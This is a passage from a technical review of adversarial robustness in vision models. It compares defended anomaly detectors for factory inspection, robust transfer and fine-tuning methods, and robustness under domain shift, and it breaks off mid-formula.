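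The noise level is one reason the same settings suit some products better than others. Cao and colleagues used a level of 100 for every product. When they doubled it to 200, clean AUC rose from 73.8% to 82.7% on carpet but fell from 99.3% to 80.8% on screws. Results for the certified version of AdvRAD, which averages the score over many noisy copies, also vary by product. With the heaviest noise they tried, it guarantees an AUC of 98.2% on grid but only 12.4% on bottles under any change of L2 size up to 0.2.

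AdvRAD's scores fell under stronger attacks. It adds fresh noise each time it runs, so Cao and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 20 draws, which lowered the robust AUC on VisA from 81.3% to 73.9%. They ran AutoAttack on only four MVTec AD categories (bottle, grid, toothbrush and wood), where the average was 96.9% under PGD and 75.6% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. These four are among AdvRAD's better categories, yet their AutoAttack average is below the 81.1% reported for the whole dataset, so the 81.1% is probably too high.

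### COBRA trains on artificial defects

In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) create the missing examples by damaging images of normal parts. Their method, COBRA, applies at least two strong augmentations in random order. It may cut the image into four tiles and shuffle them, paste a square of it elsewhere, erase a rectangle, or blur it heavily.

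Some of these changes don't produce a defect. For instance, a piece of carpet turned by 90 degrees may still look undamaged. COBRA therefore first trains a small network to recognise which augmentation an image has undergone, and uses that network's features to model the range of normal images. It accepts an altered image only if that image is less typical than about 95% of the normal ones. Otherwise it alters the image again.

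The next problem is the loss. COBRA builds on contrastive learning, which makes two lightly altered views of each image, pulls their features together, and pushes the features of all other images away. The pairs that it pushes apart are called negative pairs. But two sound screws are also a negative pair, so the ordinary loss separates images that belong together. Mirzaei and colleagues call these pairs spurious. They blur the boundary that the detector needs, and they misdirect the attacks made during training. For a view $x_1$, COBRA's loss is:

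$$L(x_1) = -\log \frac{e^{s(x_1,\,x_2)/\tau}-e^{s(x_1,\,\hat{x})/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_1,\,x_j)/\tau}}$$

The function $s$ measures the similarity of two images' features, $x_2$ is the other view of the same part, and $\hat{x}$ is its artificially damaged copy. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences, and the sum runs over $x_2$ and the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the two views become more alike and when the damaged copy becomes less like them. The sum in the denominator still includes the spurious pairs, so the new term outweighs their influence but doesn't remove it.

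A second loss trains the network to label images as normal or damaged. Ten-step PGD then searches for perturbations that raise the combined loss on both kinds of image, and the network trains on the perturbed images. At inspection, the anomaly score depends on how similar the part is to its closest match among the normal training images.

On MVTec AD, COBRA has a clean AUC of 89.1% and a robust AUC of 75.1% under PGD with 1,000 steps at ε = 2/255. Without adversarial training, it reaches 95.2% clean but 5.8% robust. Without the artificial defects, its robust AUC is 10.8%, which is strong evidence that the lack of defective training examples was the main obstacle to robustness. On VisA, the full system reaches 75.2% clean and 73.8% robust.

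On carpet, COBRA's AUC is 60.7% on clean images and 84.9% under attack. A worst-case attack can't raise the AUC, because leaving the images unchanged is always within the budget, so either this attack fell short of the worst case or the figures contain an error. Replacing carpet's score under attack with its clean score would lower the average AUC under attack only to 73.5%.

COBRA and AdvRAD fail on different products. At the same budget, COBRA keeps 74.8% on cable and AdvRAD keeps 38.9%, but on screws COBRA keeps 36.4% and AdvRAD keeps 87.6%. A factory would have to test both on its own parts.

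### COBRA on photographs, digits, streets and skin

Mirzaei and colleagues also repeated the COBRA procedure on non-industrial images. In most of these tests, one class in a dataset is normal and the rest are anomalies, so a detector trained on aeroplanes might have to flag dogs. For Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the anomalies are patches showing people, riders, cycles, motorcycles or traffic signs and lights. For ISIC2018, ordinary moles are normal and six other classes of skin lesion are anomalies. The last column gives the lowest AUC under any of the paper's attacks at the stated budget.

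| Images | ε | Clean AUC | Robust AUC, PGD | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 83.7 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 76.9 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4/255 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4/255 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4/255 | 89.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 2/255 | 85.2 | 57.0 | 53.6 |
| Cityscapes | 2/255 | 81.7 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
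| ISIC2018 | 2/255 | 81.3 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

The procedure carries over to skin images in the sense that it raises robust AUC on ISIC2018 to 56.1%, from 4.2% without adversarial training. But 56.1% is close to guessing, and 19 points below the MVTec AD figure at the same budget. Mirzaei and colleagues say that COBRA works better on flaws in texture than on differences in what an image shows, which fits most of the table. The MNIST result has the same fault as the carpet result. It comes largely from the digit 1, where AUC is 39.9% on clean images and 99.3% under attack.

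In another set of tests, one whole dataset counts as normal and a different dataset supplies the anomalies. Each cell gives the clean AUC, followed by the robust AUC under PGD.

| Source of the anomalies | CIFAR-10 is normal | CIFAR-100 is normal |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR collection | 76.0 / 63.3 | 48.7 / 27.5 |
| SVHN | 98.5 / 78.6 | 93.2 / 49.4 |
| MNIST | 80.8 / 85.8 | 77.8 / 54.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.8 / 75.7 | 58.2 / 32.9 |
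| ImageNet | 85.5 / 53.1 | 69.1 / 32.3 |

None of these figures measures transfer, although each test uses two collections. The detector has trained on the normal collection, and the other only supplies images to reject.

### Larger budgets

COBRA's robustness falls quickly as the budget grows. At 8/255, its robust AUC is 34.2% on MVTec AD, 35.5% on ISIC2018, 32.8% on Cityscapes and 28.6% on ImageNet. Among the datasets in this test, it stays high only on Fashion-MNIST, at 89.1%. An 8/255 attack exceeds the training budget for large images, which the paper gives as 4/255 in one place and 2/255 in another.

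*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025), from a group that shares members with the COBRA team, did better at this budget. It creates artificial defects by damaging only a small rectangle of the image, placed on the part rather than the background. This makes the defects more realistic, and because the altered pixels are known exactly, the network can also learn to locate damage. Under PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255, PatchGuard has a robust AUC of 71.1% on MVTec AD, 74.3% on VisA and 82.1% on BTAD. Its clean AUC on MVTec AD is 88.1%, about 11 points below the best undefended detectors. Nafez and colleagues say that it also outperforms earlier methods under attack on medical datasets, including BraTS2021 brain scans.

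### What carries over to the next product

AdvRAD and COBRA both apply the same method to many products, but they train a separate detector for each one on that product's normal images. Neither paper reports a detector trained on one product and attacked on another. Repeating the training is slow. COBRA took 95 hours to train for MVTec AD, compared with 9 hours without the adversarial part.

Reusing such a detector unchanged on another product would make little sense even without an attacker, because a model whose only normal examples are grids should flag every carpet as abnormal, damaged or not. A fairer test of transfer would keep the network fixed and replace only the examples of normal parts.

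Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, come close to this design. They use DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, as a frozen backbone for all 33 categories of three industrial datasets. For each product, the detector stores features from one to eight normal images and scores a new part by its distance from them. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels several times and takes the median result. It also passes the features through a small network trained on the same normal images to undo the effect of an attack.

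With four reference images and PGD at 8/255, robust AUC was 76.2% on MVTec AD, 61.8% on VisA and 59.4% on MPDD, a dataset of metal parts. An adaptive attack through the shifts and the small network lowered AUC to 67.1% on MVTec AD and 55.4% on MPDD. Khan and Krawczyk report that their defence beats PatchGuard, which they measured at 68.3% on MVTec AD, but under the adaptive attack their defence scores below that. Their attacks also use a stand-in for the detector's distance measure, so a more direct attack might lower the scores further.

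DINOv2 had no adversarial training here, so these results don't show whether a robust backbone helps on a new product. An earlier detector, ZARND, gives some indication, because it takes features from an adversarially trained network and compares them with those of normal images. In the COBRA team's tests at 2/255, ZARND had a robust AUC of 30.1% on MVTec AD and 14.6% on ISIC2018. The MVTec AD score is well above the 7.2% of PatchCore, a similar detector with ordinary features, but still worse than guessing.

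## Fine-tuning a robust network for a new image domain

ZARND used features from an adversarially trained network, yet attacks still succeeded on factory and skin images. Classifiers allow a more direct test of whether robustness carries over. An engineer takes a network that resists attacks on its source domain, adapts it to target images and then attacks it. How well the adapted network resists attacks depends mainly on how many layers the engineer retrains and whether the target training includes attacks.

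### A frozen backbone with a new final layer

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, first looked for the part of a network that makes it robust. They took adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers with 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks, and retrained only those on clean images. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained the final blocks but dropped suddenly when they also retrained earlier ones. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features the earlier layers compute.

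If so, an engineer could keep those layers fixed and train only a new final layer for the target task:

$$\min_{w}\ \ell\big(z(x,\theta^{*}),\,y,\,w\big)$$

The function $z$ turns an image $x$ into features, using the frozen weights $\theta^{*}$ of the robust network. The new layer has weights $w$, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$. The target images are clean, so this training takes as little compute as ordinary training of a single layer.

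| Source of the frozen features | Target | ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 8/255 | 64.96 | 25.16 |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8/255 | 58.48 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33 | 22.66 |
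| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88 | 15.21 |

Ordinary backbones given the same treatment scored 0.05% or less under attack in every case. The robust features therefore transferred some resistance, but much less than adversarial training on the target dataset would have given. A network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 reached 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy at 8/255. At 5/255, direct adversarial training gave robust accuracy of 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100, about twice what the frozen ImageNet features gave.

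Much of the loss in robustness appears even between two halves of the same dataset. On the half of CIFAR-100 used to train the backbone, about 39% of correctly classified images remained correct under attack. On the other half, which had the same image size and style but new classes, 27% did.

Shafahi and colleagues argue that the transferred classifier still matches direct adversarial training. They average its results on the two halves of CIFAR-100, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, and compare this with 59.87% and 22.76% for a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. But each half-classifier chooses among only 50 labels, which is an easier task, so the comparison favours transfer.

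With few CIFAR-100 images per class, the frozen backbone had higher clean and robust accuracy than a robust ImageNet backbone with adversarial fine-tuning, and it trained three times faster. Adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness when there were more images. The frozen backbone may therefore suit factories with few images of defects, although the test used small photographs.

A further experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows that accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness. They replaced the single new layer on top of an ordinary ImageNet backbone with a deeper stack. With five hidden layers, accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 6.61%, although nothing in the training had encouraged robustness. They suspected that the loss had flattened out and left PGD with almost no gradient, much as in defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss, brought accuracy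 back to 0.00%. On a robust backbone, the deeper stacks remained robust against that attack too.

### Retraining every layer without losing the features

Freezing the robust features costs clean accuracy. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a frozen ordinary backbone reached 83.05% on clean images, 11 points more than the robust one. Retraining all the layers would let the features adapt to the new images, but clean images alone give the network no reason to stay robust. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original features, an idea they took from research on networks that learn tasks one after another:

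$$\min_{w,\theta}\ \ell\big(z(x,\theta),\,y,\,w\big)+\lambda_d\,\big\|z(x,\theta)-z_0(x,\theta_r^{*})\big\|_2$$

Here $z_0(x,\theta_r^{*})$ stands for the features that the original robust network gives the same clean image, and $\lambda_d$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers computed the original features once and stored them. They trained only the final layer for the first half of the run and all the weights after that. These are the results from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

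| Penalty $\lambda_d$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.0025 | 81.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.01 | 77.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| Frozen features | 72.1 | 17.7 |

With almost no penalty, the network learns the new task well but loses nearly all its robustness. With a penalty of 0.005, it keeps as much robust accuracy as the frozen version and gains seven points on clean images. The right penalty depends on the task. In transfer between the two halves of CIFAR-100, a penalty of 0.005 lowered robust accuracy from 15.86% to 10.52%, while 0.01 kept it at 15.68% and raised clean accuracy by almost five points.

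The penalty recovers clean accuracy but adds hardly any robustness. No setting comes near the 45.84% from direct adversarial training. The figures may be somewhat high because the group tested these networks only with PGD, a year before AutoAttack appeared.

### Attacks during the target training

Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, also transferred networks from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, using a smaller network with 56 layers. They varied the training on both datasets and the number of layers retrained. Their adversarial training used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under white-box PGD with a budget of about 8/255.

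| Source training | Target training | Final layer only | Final 18 layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Clean | 64.9 / 12.0 | 84.6 / 12.5 | 91.4 / 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 52.2 / 0.0 | 60.8 / 1.0 | 81.5 / 39.2 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 61.3 / 20.3 | 81.3 / 39.1 | 82.6 / 41.3 |

Retraining the whole network on clean images, as people usually do when they fine-tune a downloaded robust backbone, removed all the robustness.

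The second row is the control, an ordinary backbone with the same target training. Davchev and colleagues report a main gain of 5.2 points, from 36.1% for adversarial training from scratch to 41.3% with a robust backbone. An ordinary backbone accounts for 3.1 of those points, so the robust one adds only 2.1. When the early layers stay frozen, though, the robust backbone accounts for almost all of the score. With adversarial training of the final 18 layers, the network scores 39.1% on robust features and 1.0% on ordinary ones.

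Measured robustness also depends on which network the attack images are made against. Davchev and colleagues also tested with PGD images made against a different network, a DenseNet. The robust backbone with 18 cleanly retrained layers classified 81.6% of those images correctly, but only 12.5% of the images made against itself. The first test alone would have made the defence appear to transfer almost completely.

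*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes the weaker kind of attacker, who downloads a public backbone and uses it to make images that fool any classifier built on it. The aim is a single adversarially tuned backbone that stays robust across many tasks without further adversarial training. That would help against an attacker who knows only the public weights, but it leaves open what happens when the attacker obtains the fine-tuned classifier, which is the case the factory tests assumed.

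### Higher clean accuracy is not transferred robustness

In 2020, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*) and Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*) fine-tuned robust ImageNet networks on other image collections. Both groups found that the robust networks often ended up more accurate on the new task than ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. The two papers are often cited as evidence that robustness carries over, but "better" in their titles refers to accuracy on clean images, which does not measure how the fine-tuned networks respond to an attack.

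*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the misreading by listing the Salman paper, along with that of Shafahi and colleagues, among works that observed downstream tasks inheriting robustness. Only the Shafahi paper supports this reading, and only for networks whose features stay frozen or close to the originals. A network in the Davchev experiment had 91.4% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy, which shows that high accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness.

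Robust backbones do not always improve clean accuracy either. Shafahi and colleagues measured 90.49% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with frozen features from an ordinary ImageNet network and 88.33% with features from a robust one. The perturbation budget used to train the source network may explain part of the disagreement, since Salman and colleagues tested many budgets and found that the best one depended on the target dataset.

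### Why robust fine-tuning can fail to learn the task

Most backbones in public repositories have had no adversarial training, so an engineer who wants a robust classifier usually has to start from an ordinary one and train it against attacks during fine-tuning. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested this on six ordinary backbones and five collections of photographs. Many of the networks barely learned the new task under the standard procedure, which uses the full attack budget in every epoch (one pass through the training images). At a budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer reached 80% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, a collection of varied objects, but 7.7% on FGVC-Aircraft, where the classes are 100 variants of aircraft.

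Ngnawé and colleagues traced the failure to a delay at the start of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch because the backbone already supplies useful features. A full-strength attack distorts those features, leaving the new final layer, which starts from random weights, with little useful information to learn from. In 50-epoch runs at an attack strength of 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with worse final networks, with a correlation above 90%. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the delay causes the whole loss.

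Even with a perturbation budget of 1/255, clean accuracy fell by as much as 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The drop was usually largest where the classes resemble each other. This is a concern for factories, because a sound part and a scratched one differ less than most pairs of objects in Caltech-256.

### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy is to let the network learn the task first. In epoch $t$, the training uses the budget $\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where $\varepsilon_g$ is the final budget and

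$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues call this epsilon-scheduling, and set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$ for runs of 50 epochs. With a final budget of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The budget reaches 1.6/255 by epoch 22 and stays at the full 4/255 for the last quarter of the run. The table gives averages over the six backbones at that final budget, in per cent.

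| Target | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, rising ε | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | 65.4 | 81.0 | 43.0 | 48.9 |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.2 | 77.4 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0 | 70.8 | 18.8 | 21.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 25.7 | 82.4 | 14.2 | 45.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6.4 | 69.2 | 3.5 | 29.8 |

Over all 30 combinations, the schedule raises average clean accuracy from 38% to 76% and robust accuracy from 21% to 36%. At 8/255, where the fixed budget almost always fails, clean accuracy rises from 19% to 69% and robust accuracy from 8% to 22%. The robust figures come from a ten-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They seem reliable, because full AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points when run on the Swin networks trained with the schedule for aircraft and cars.

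Most of the schedule's gain in robust accuracy comes from networks that had failed with the fixed budget. Where the fixed budget had worked reasonably well, the schedule sometimes traded robustness for higher clean accuracy. The fixed budget had the higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations at 4/255, including Stanford Dogs with each of the four backbones trained only on labelled images.

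Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge the result by "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to $\varepsilon_g$. The schedule improves this average for every ordinary backbone and dataset. Expected robustness is a suitable measure when perturbations of all sizes are equally likely. But an attacker who can choose the size will use the whole budget, so ordinary robust accuracy is still the better measure in that case.

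How steeply the perturbation size rises matters more than the clean phase before it. When the researchers raised it from zero to 4/255 in one step at epoch 12, a Swin network on Stanford Cars ended with 1.9% clean accuracy. A steady rise over all 50 epochs, with no clean phase, gave 82.3% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% for the standard schedule. Ending the rise at epoch 30 instead of 37 gave 83.0% clean and 47.3% robust accuracy. The researchers had chosen the standard values from runs on aircraft images, so another domain may need different ones.

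### Is a robust backbone still worth having?

The same group applied both procedures to four robust backbones. The table below shows the results at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Backbone | Budget during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 | 83.3 / 61.5 |
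| Ordinary | Rising | 78.4 / 38.0 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 89.4 / 61.5 |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 85.2 / 67.1 |
| Robust | Rising | 80.2 / 49.7 | 88.4 / 63.9 | 87.9 / 66.9 |

The schedule closes the gap in clean accuracy, but the robust backbone stays ahead under attack, by 24 points on aircraft, 11 on cars and 6 on Caltech-256 when each backbone uses the procedure that suits it. It keeps this lead even though the ordinary ConvNeXt trained on a larger version of ImageNet. This is stronger evidence for reusing robust weights than the two-point difference in the Davchev experiment. The robust backbone also needs the schedule less, and on aircraft the schedule lowers its robust accuracy by 12 points.

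A larger comparison seems to point the other way. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 40 backbones on six image datasets, using two adversarial training losses. They measured accuracy on clean images, under common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. When they trained only the final layer, or all layers for five epochs, robust backbones took the first three places. After 50 epochs of full training, an ordinary ConvNeXt came first, and the best robust backbone came ninth out of 80 combinations of backbone and loss.

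Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The ranking by Heuillet and colleagues rewards a network for clean images and corruptions as well as for resistance to attack, which favours backbones with high clean accuracy. Only five of the 40 backbones were robust, and all five had learned from the smaller version of ImageNet. The winning network also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with this loss:

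$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term rewards the correct answer on the clean image $x$. The second penalises a difference between the model's answers for $x$ and for its attacked copy $x'$, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Because the network learns from clean images at every step, TRADES may avoid the slow start that Ngnawé and colleagues saw with the standard loss, although neither study tested this explanation.

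Heuillet and colleagues found that robust backbones performed better only when the fine-tuning was short or confined to the final layer, and both restrictions greatly reduce accuracy. Averaged over all datasets and tests, the best network reached about 66% accuracy after 50 epochs of full training, but only about 41% after five epochs and 43% when only a new final layer was trained.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to resistance

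Even an undefended network has some resistance to very small perturbations, and fine-tuning changes it. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer on clean images with seven methods, attacking it repeatedly during training. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%. Li and colleagues think that the network first adapts its general features and later learns details that predict the label but are easy to disturb.

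The methods were compared by the area under each method's curve, which plots the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it reached. A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Only the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | Small modules inserted between layers | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
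| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | The final layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit was clearly best on the two CIFAR collections. On each of the other three, Compacter led BitFit by 0.01, too little to support a preference. Full fine-tuning and linear probing did worse than both on almost every collection. Changing a small part of the network throughout its depth therefore seems to preserve more than changing all of it or only its final layer. However, all the areas are small, and none of these networks is defended. Separate tests are needed to show whether the ranking holds for a robust backbone, or when the small modules themselves undergo adversarial training.

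John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned three ordinary ImageNet networks on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN. They conclude that robustness varies with the data and the attack, and that ResNet-50 does well on the CIFAR collections and MobileNet on MNIST. Their figures can't support a choice of backbone. The paper reports only the highest and lowest accuracy over budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, PGD never reduced accuracy below 23.20%, even though the budgets extended to half the brightness range. Shafahi and Davchev and their colleagues reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero with a budget about one-sixteenth as large.

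The random noise results are just as odd. ResNet-50 had 92.44% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and at most 51.15% with noise, although the weakest noise should have been invisible. DenseNet's accuracies under noise and under the fast gradient sign method are identical to two decimal places on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. An error in preparing the images or in the attack code seems more likely than a real effect.

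### Satellite and medical images

The robust fine-tuning results so far come almost entirely from photographs of everyday objects, animals and vehicles. The exception is Land-Use, a collection of satellite images that Heuillet and colleagues included among their six targets. The best network on Land-Use stayed above 80% accuracy on all five tests, including AutoAttack at 4/255. Among the photograph collections, only Caltech-101 did as well. Land-Use's difference from web photographs was therefore no great obstacle, perhaps because kinds of land use differ more visibly than models of aircraft do. The result supports fine-tuning with attacks on target images, but it does not measure how much robust source weights contributed, because it comes from the best of 80 combinations.

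Robustness may be harder to transfer to medical images. *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation* (2024) attributes the vulnerability of fine-tuned medical models to the gap between medical and natural images. To narrow that gap, the proposed defence adapts the texture and colour of the medical images during transfer, rather than adapting the backbone to them as robust fine-tuning does. It made attacks less effective in the paper's tests.

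The perturbation budget used in training may also need adjusting. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) extended several adversarial training methods from natural to medical images. On tasks where one image can carry several diagnoses, training with a smaller budget improved accuracy on clean images. The survey attributes this to the similar backgrounds and anatomy in medical images, which make slightly perturbed copies useful extra training examples. Parts on a production line also look alike, so an inspection network might benefit too, but the survey warns that a smaller budget may reduce robustness.

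## Robust classifiers tested on domains they never saw

Robust fine-tuning needs images from the target domain, which aren't always available. For example, privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing its tissue slides with the company that built the classifier, so the hospital has to run the classifier unchanged. The labels still fit because the task is still to detect tumours, but the hospital's slides come from a different source than the training images and may look different.

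### Training on several domains and testing on another

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, used image collections that each contain several domains with the same labels. PACS has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, so a network might train on the first three and then classify sketches without any adaptation. OfficeHome also mixes styles, VLCS combines older photograph collections, and TerraIncognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras in different places. They also trained networks on medical images, using CAMELYON17 tissue images from four hospitals, and tested them on images from another hospital.

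Each network was a ResNet-50 that started from ordinary ImageNet weights. One group had ordinary training, a second trained on an equal mix of clean images and five-step PGD images, and a third used the TRADES loss. The perturbation budget was 2/255 in training and testing. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary, target | PGD, source | PGD, target | TRADES, source | TRADES, target |
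|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 / 0.3 | 92.8 / 76.0 | 75.3 / 56.7 | 91.2 / 79.9 | 72.3 / 58.0 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 52.3 | 52.2 / 34.0 | 69.1 / 54.5 | 48.5 / 35.8 |
| VLCS | 74.6 / 0.0 | 79.7 / 58.8 | 69.2 / 47.1 | 78.6 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 52.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 / 0.0 | 71.6 / 52.9 | 27.5 / 4.0 | 69.8 / 58.6 | 25.3 / 5.5 |
| CAMELYON17 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 95.3 / 83.3 | 91.4 / 61.0 | 93.6 / 85.9 | 90.5 / 67.6 |

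On four of the five collections, the adversarially trained networks keep a good part of their robust accuracy in a domain they never saw, while the ordinary networks have almost none. The exception is TerraIncognita, where even the ordinary network recognises fewer than half of the animals at a new location, and the adversarially trained ones fall to about 5% accuracy under attack.

TRADES has higher robust accuracy than PGD training in the source domains of every collection and in every target domain. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that more robustness at the source leads to more robustness at the target. Two training methods are weak evidence for a general rule, and OfficeHome is a slight exception at a budget of 4/255. There, TRADES is 2.7 points behind PGD training at the source but 1.2 points ahead at the target, well within the variation between runs.

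The rule also applies only to models facing the same change of domain. The PGD network on VLCS and the TRADES network on TerraIncognita have almost the same robust accuracy at the source, 58.8% and 58.6%, but 47.1% and 5.5% at the target. Robust accuracy at the source therefore helps in choosing between two models, but it does not predict how much either will lose.

Robust training lowered clean accuracy in the unseen domains too. On PACS, accuracy fell from 80.2% with ordinary training to 75.3% with PGD and 72.3% with TRADES. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with Salman and colleagues, whose robust networks often did better on new tasks, but only after fine-tuning on target images.

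The hospital result, which they call promising, is less reassuring than it looks because the task has only two labels. If tumours appear in about half of the images, a program that always answers "no tumour" has a robust accuracy of about 50%, since no attack can change its answer. The PGD network's robust accuracy is 61.0%, only about 11 points higher.

### Separating lost accuracy from lost robustness

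Robust accuracy can fall in a new domain for two reasons. The model may misclassify more images before anyone attacks them, or attacks may succeed on more of the images that it still classifies correctly. Write $c$ for clean accuracy, $r$ for robust accuracy and $q = r/c$ for the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. With $s$ for source and $t$ for target, the loss of robust accuracy splits into two parts:

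$$r_s - r_t = (c_s - c_t)\,q_s \;+\; c_t\,(q_s - q_t)$$

Out of every 1,000 source images from PACS, the network with PGD training classifies 928 correctly without an attack and 760 under attack, so 81.9% of its correct answers remain correct under attack. Out of every 1,000 target images, it classifies 753 correctly without an attack and 567 under attack, or 75.3%. If the target percentage had also been 81.9%, the network would have classified about 616 target images correctly under attack. The fall from 760 to 616 is due to lower clean accuracy, and only the further fall from 616 to 567 is due to weaker resistance to the attack.

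The same calculation for all five collections gives these losses for PGD training, in percentage points:

| Images | Total loss of robust accuracy | From lower clean accuracy | From weaker resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 19.3 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| OfficeHome | 18.3 | 14.4 | 3.9 |
| VLCS | 11.6 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 48.9 | 32.5 | 16.4 |
| CAMELYON17 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 18.9 |

Robust accuracy falls by similar amounts on PACS and CAMELYON17, but for different reasons. On the sketches and cartoons in PACS, the loss comes mostly from failing to recognise the objects even without an attack, so a network that generalised better would recover much of it. At the new hospital in CAMELYON17, accuracy at recognising tumours in clean images falls by only four points, but attacks succeed far more often. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would miss this problem.

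The split depends on which change is calculated first. Starting with the weaker resistance would give 13.2 and 6.1 points for PACS, and 2.6 and 19.7 for CAMELYON17, so the contrast between the two datasets remains.

### Certified robustness in a new domain

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certified robustness, using randomised smoothing, the method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. If the winning answer has a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation with an L2 size below

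$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

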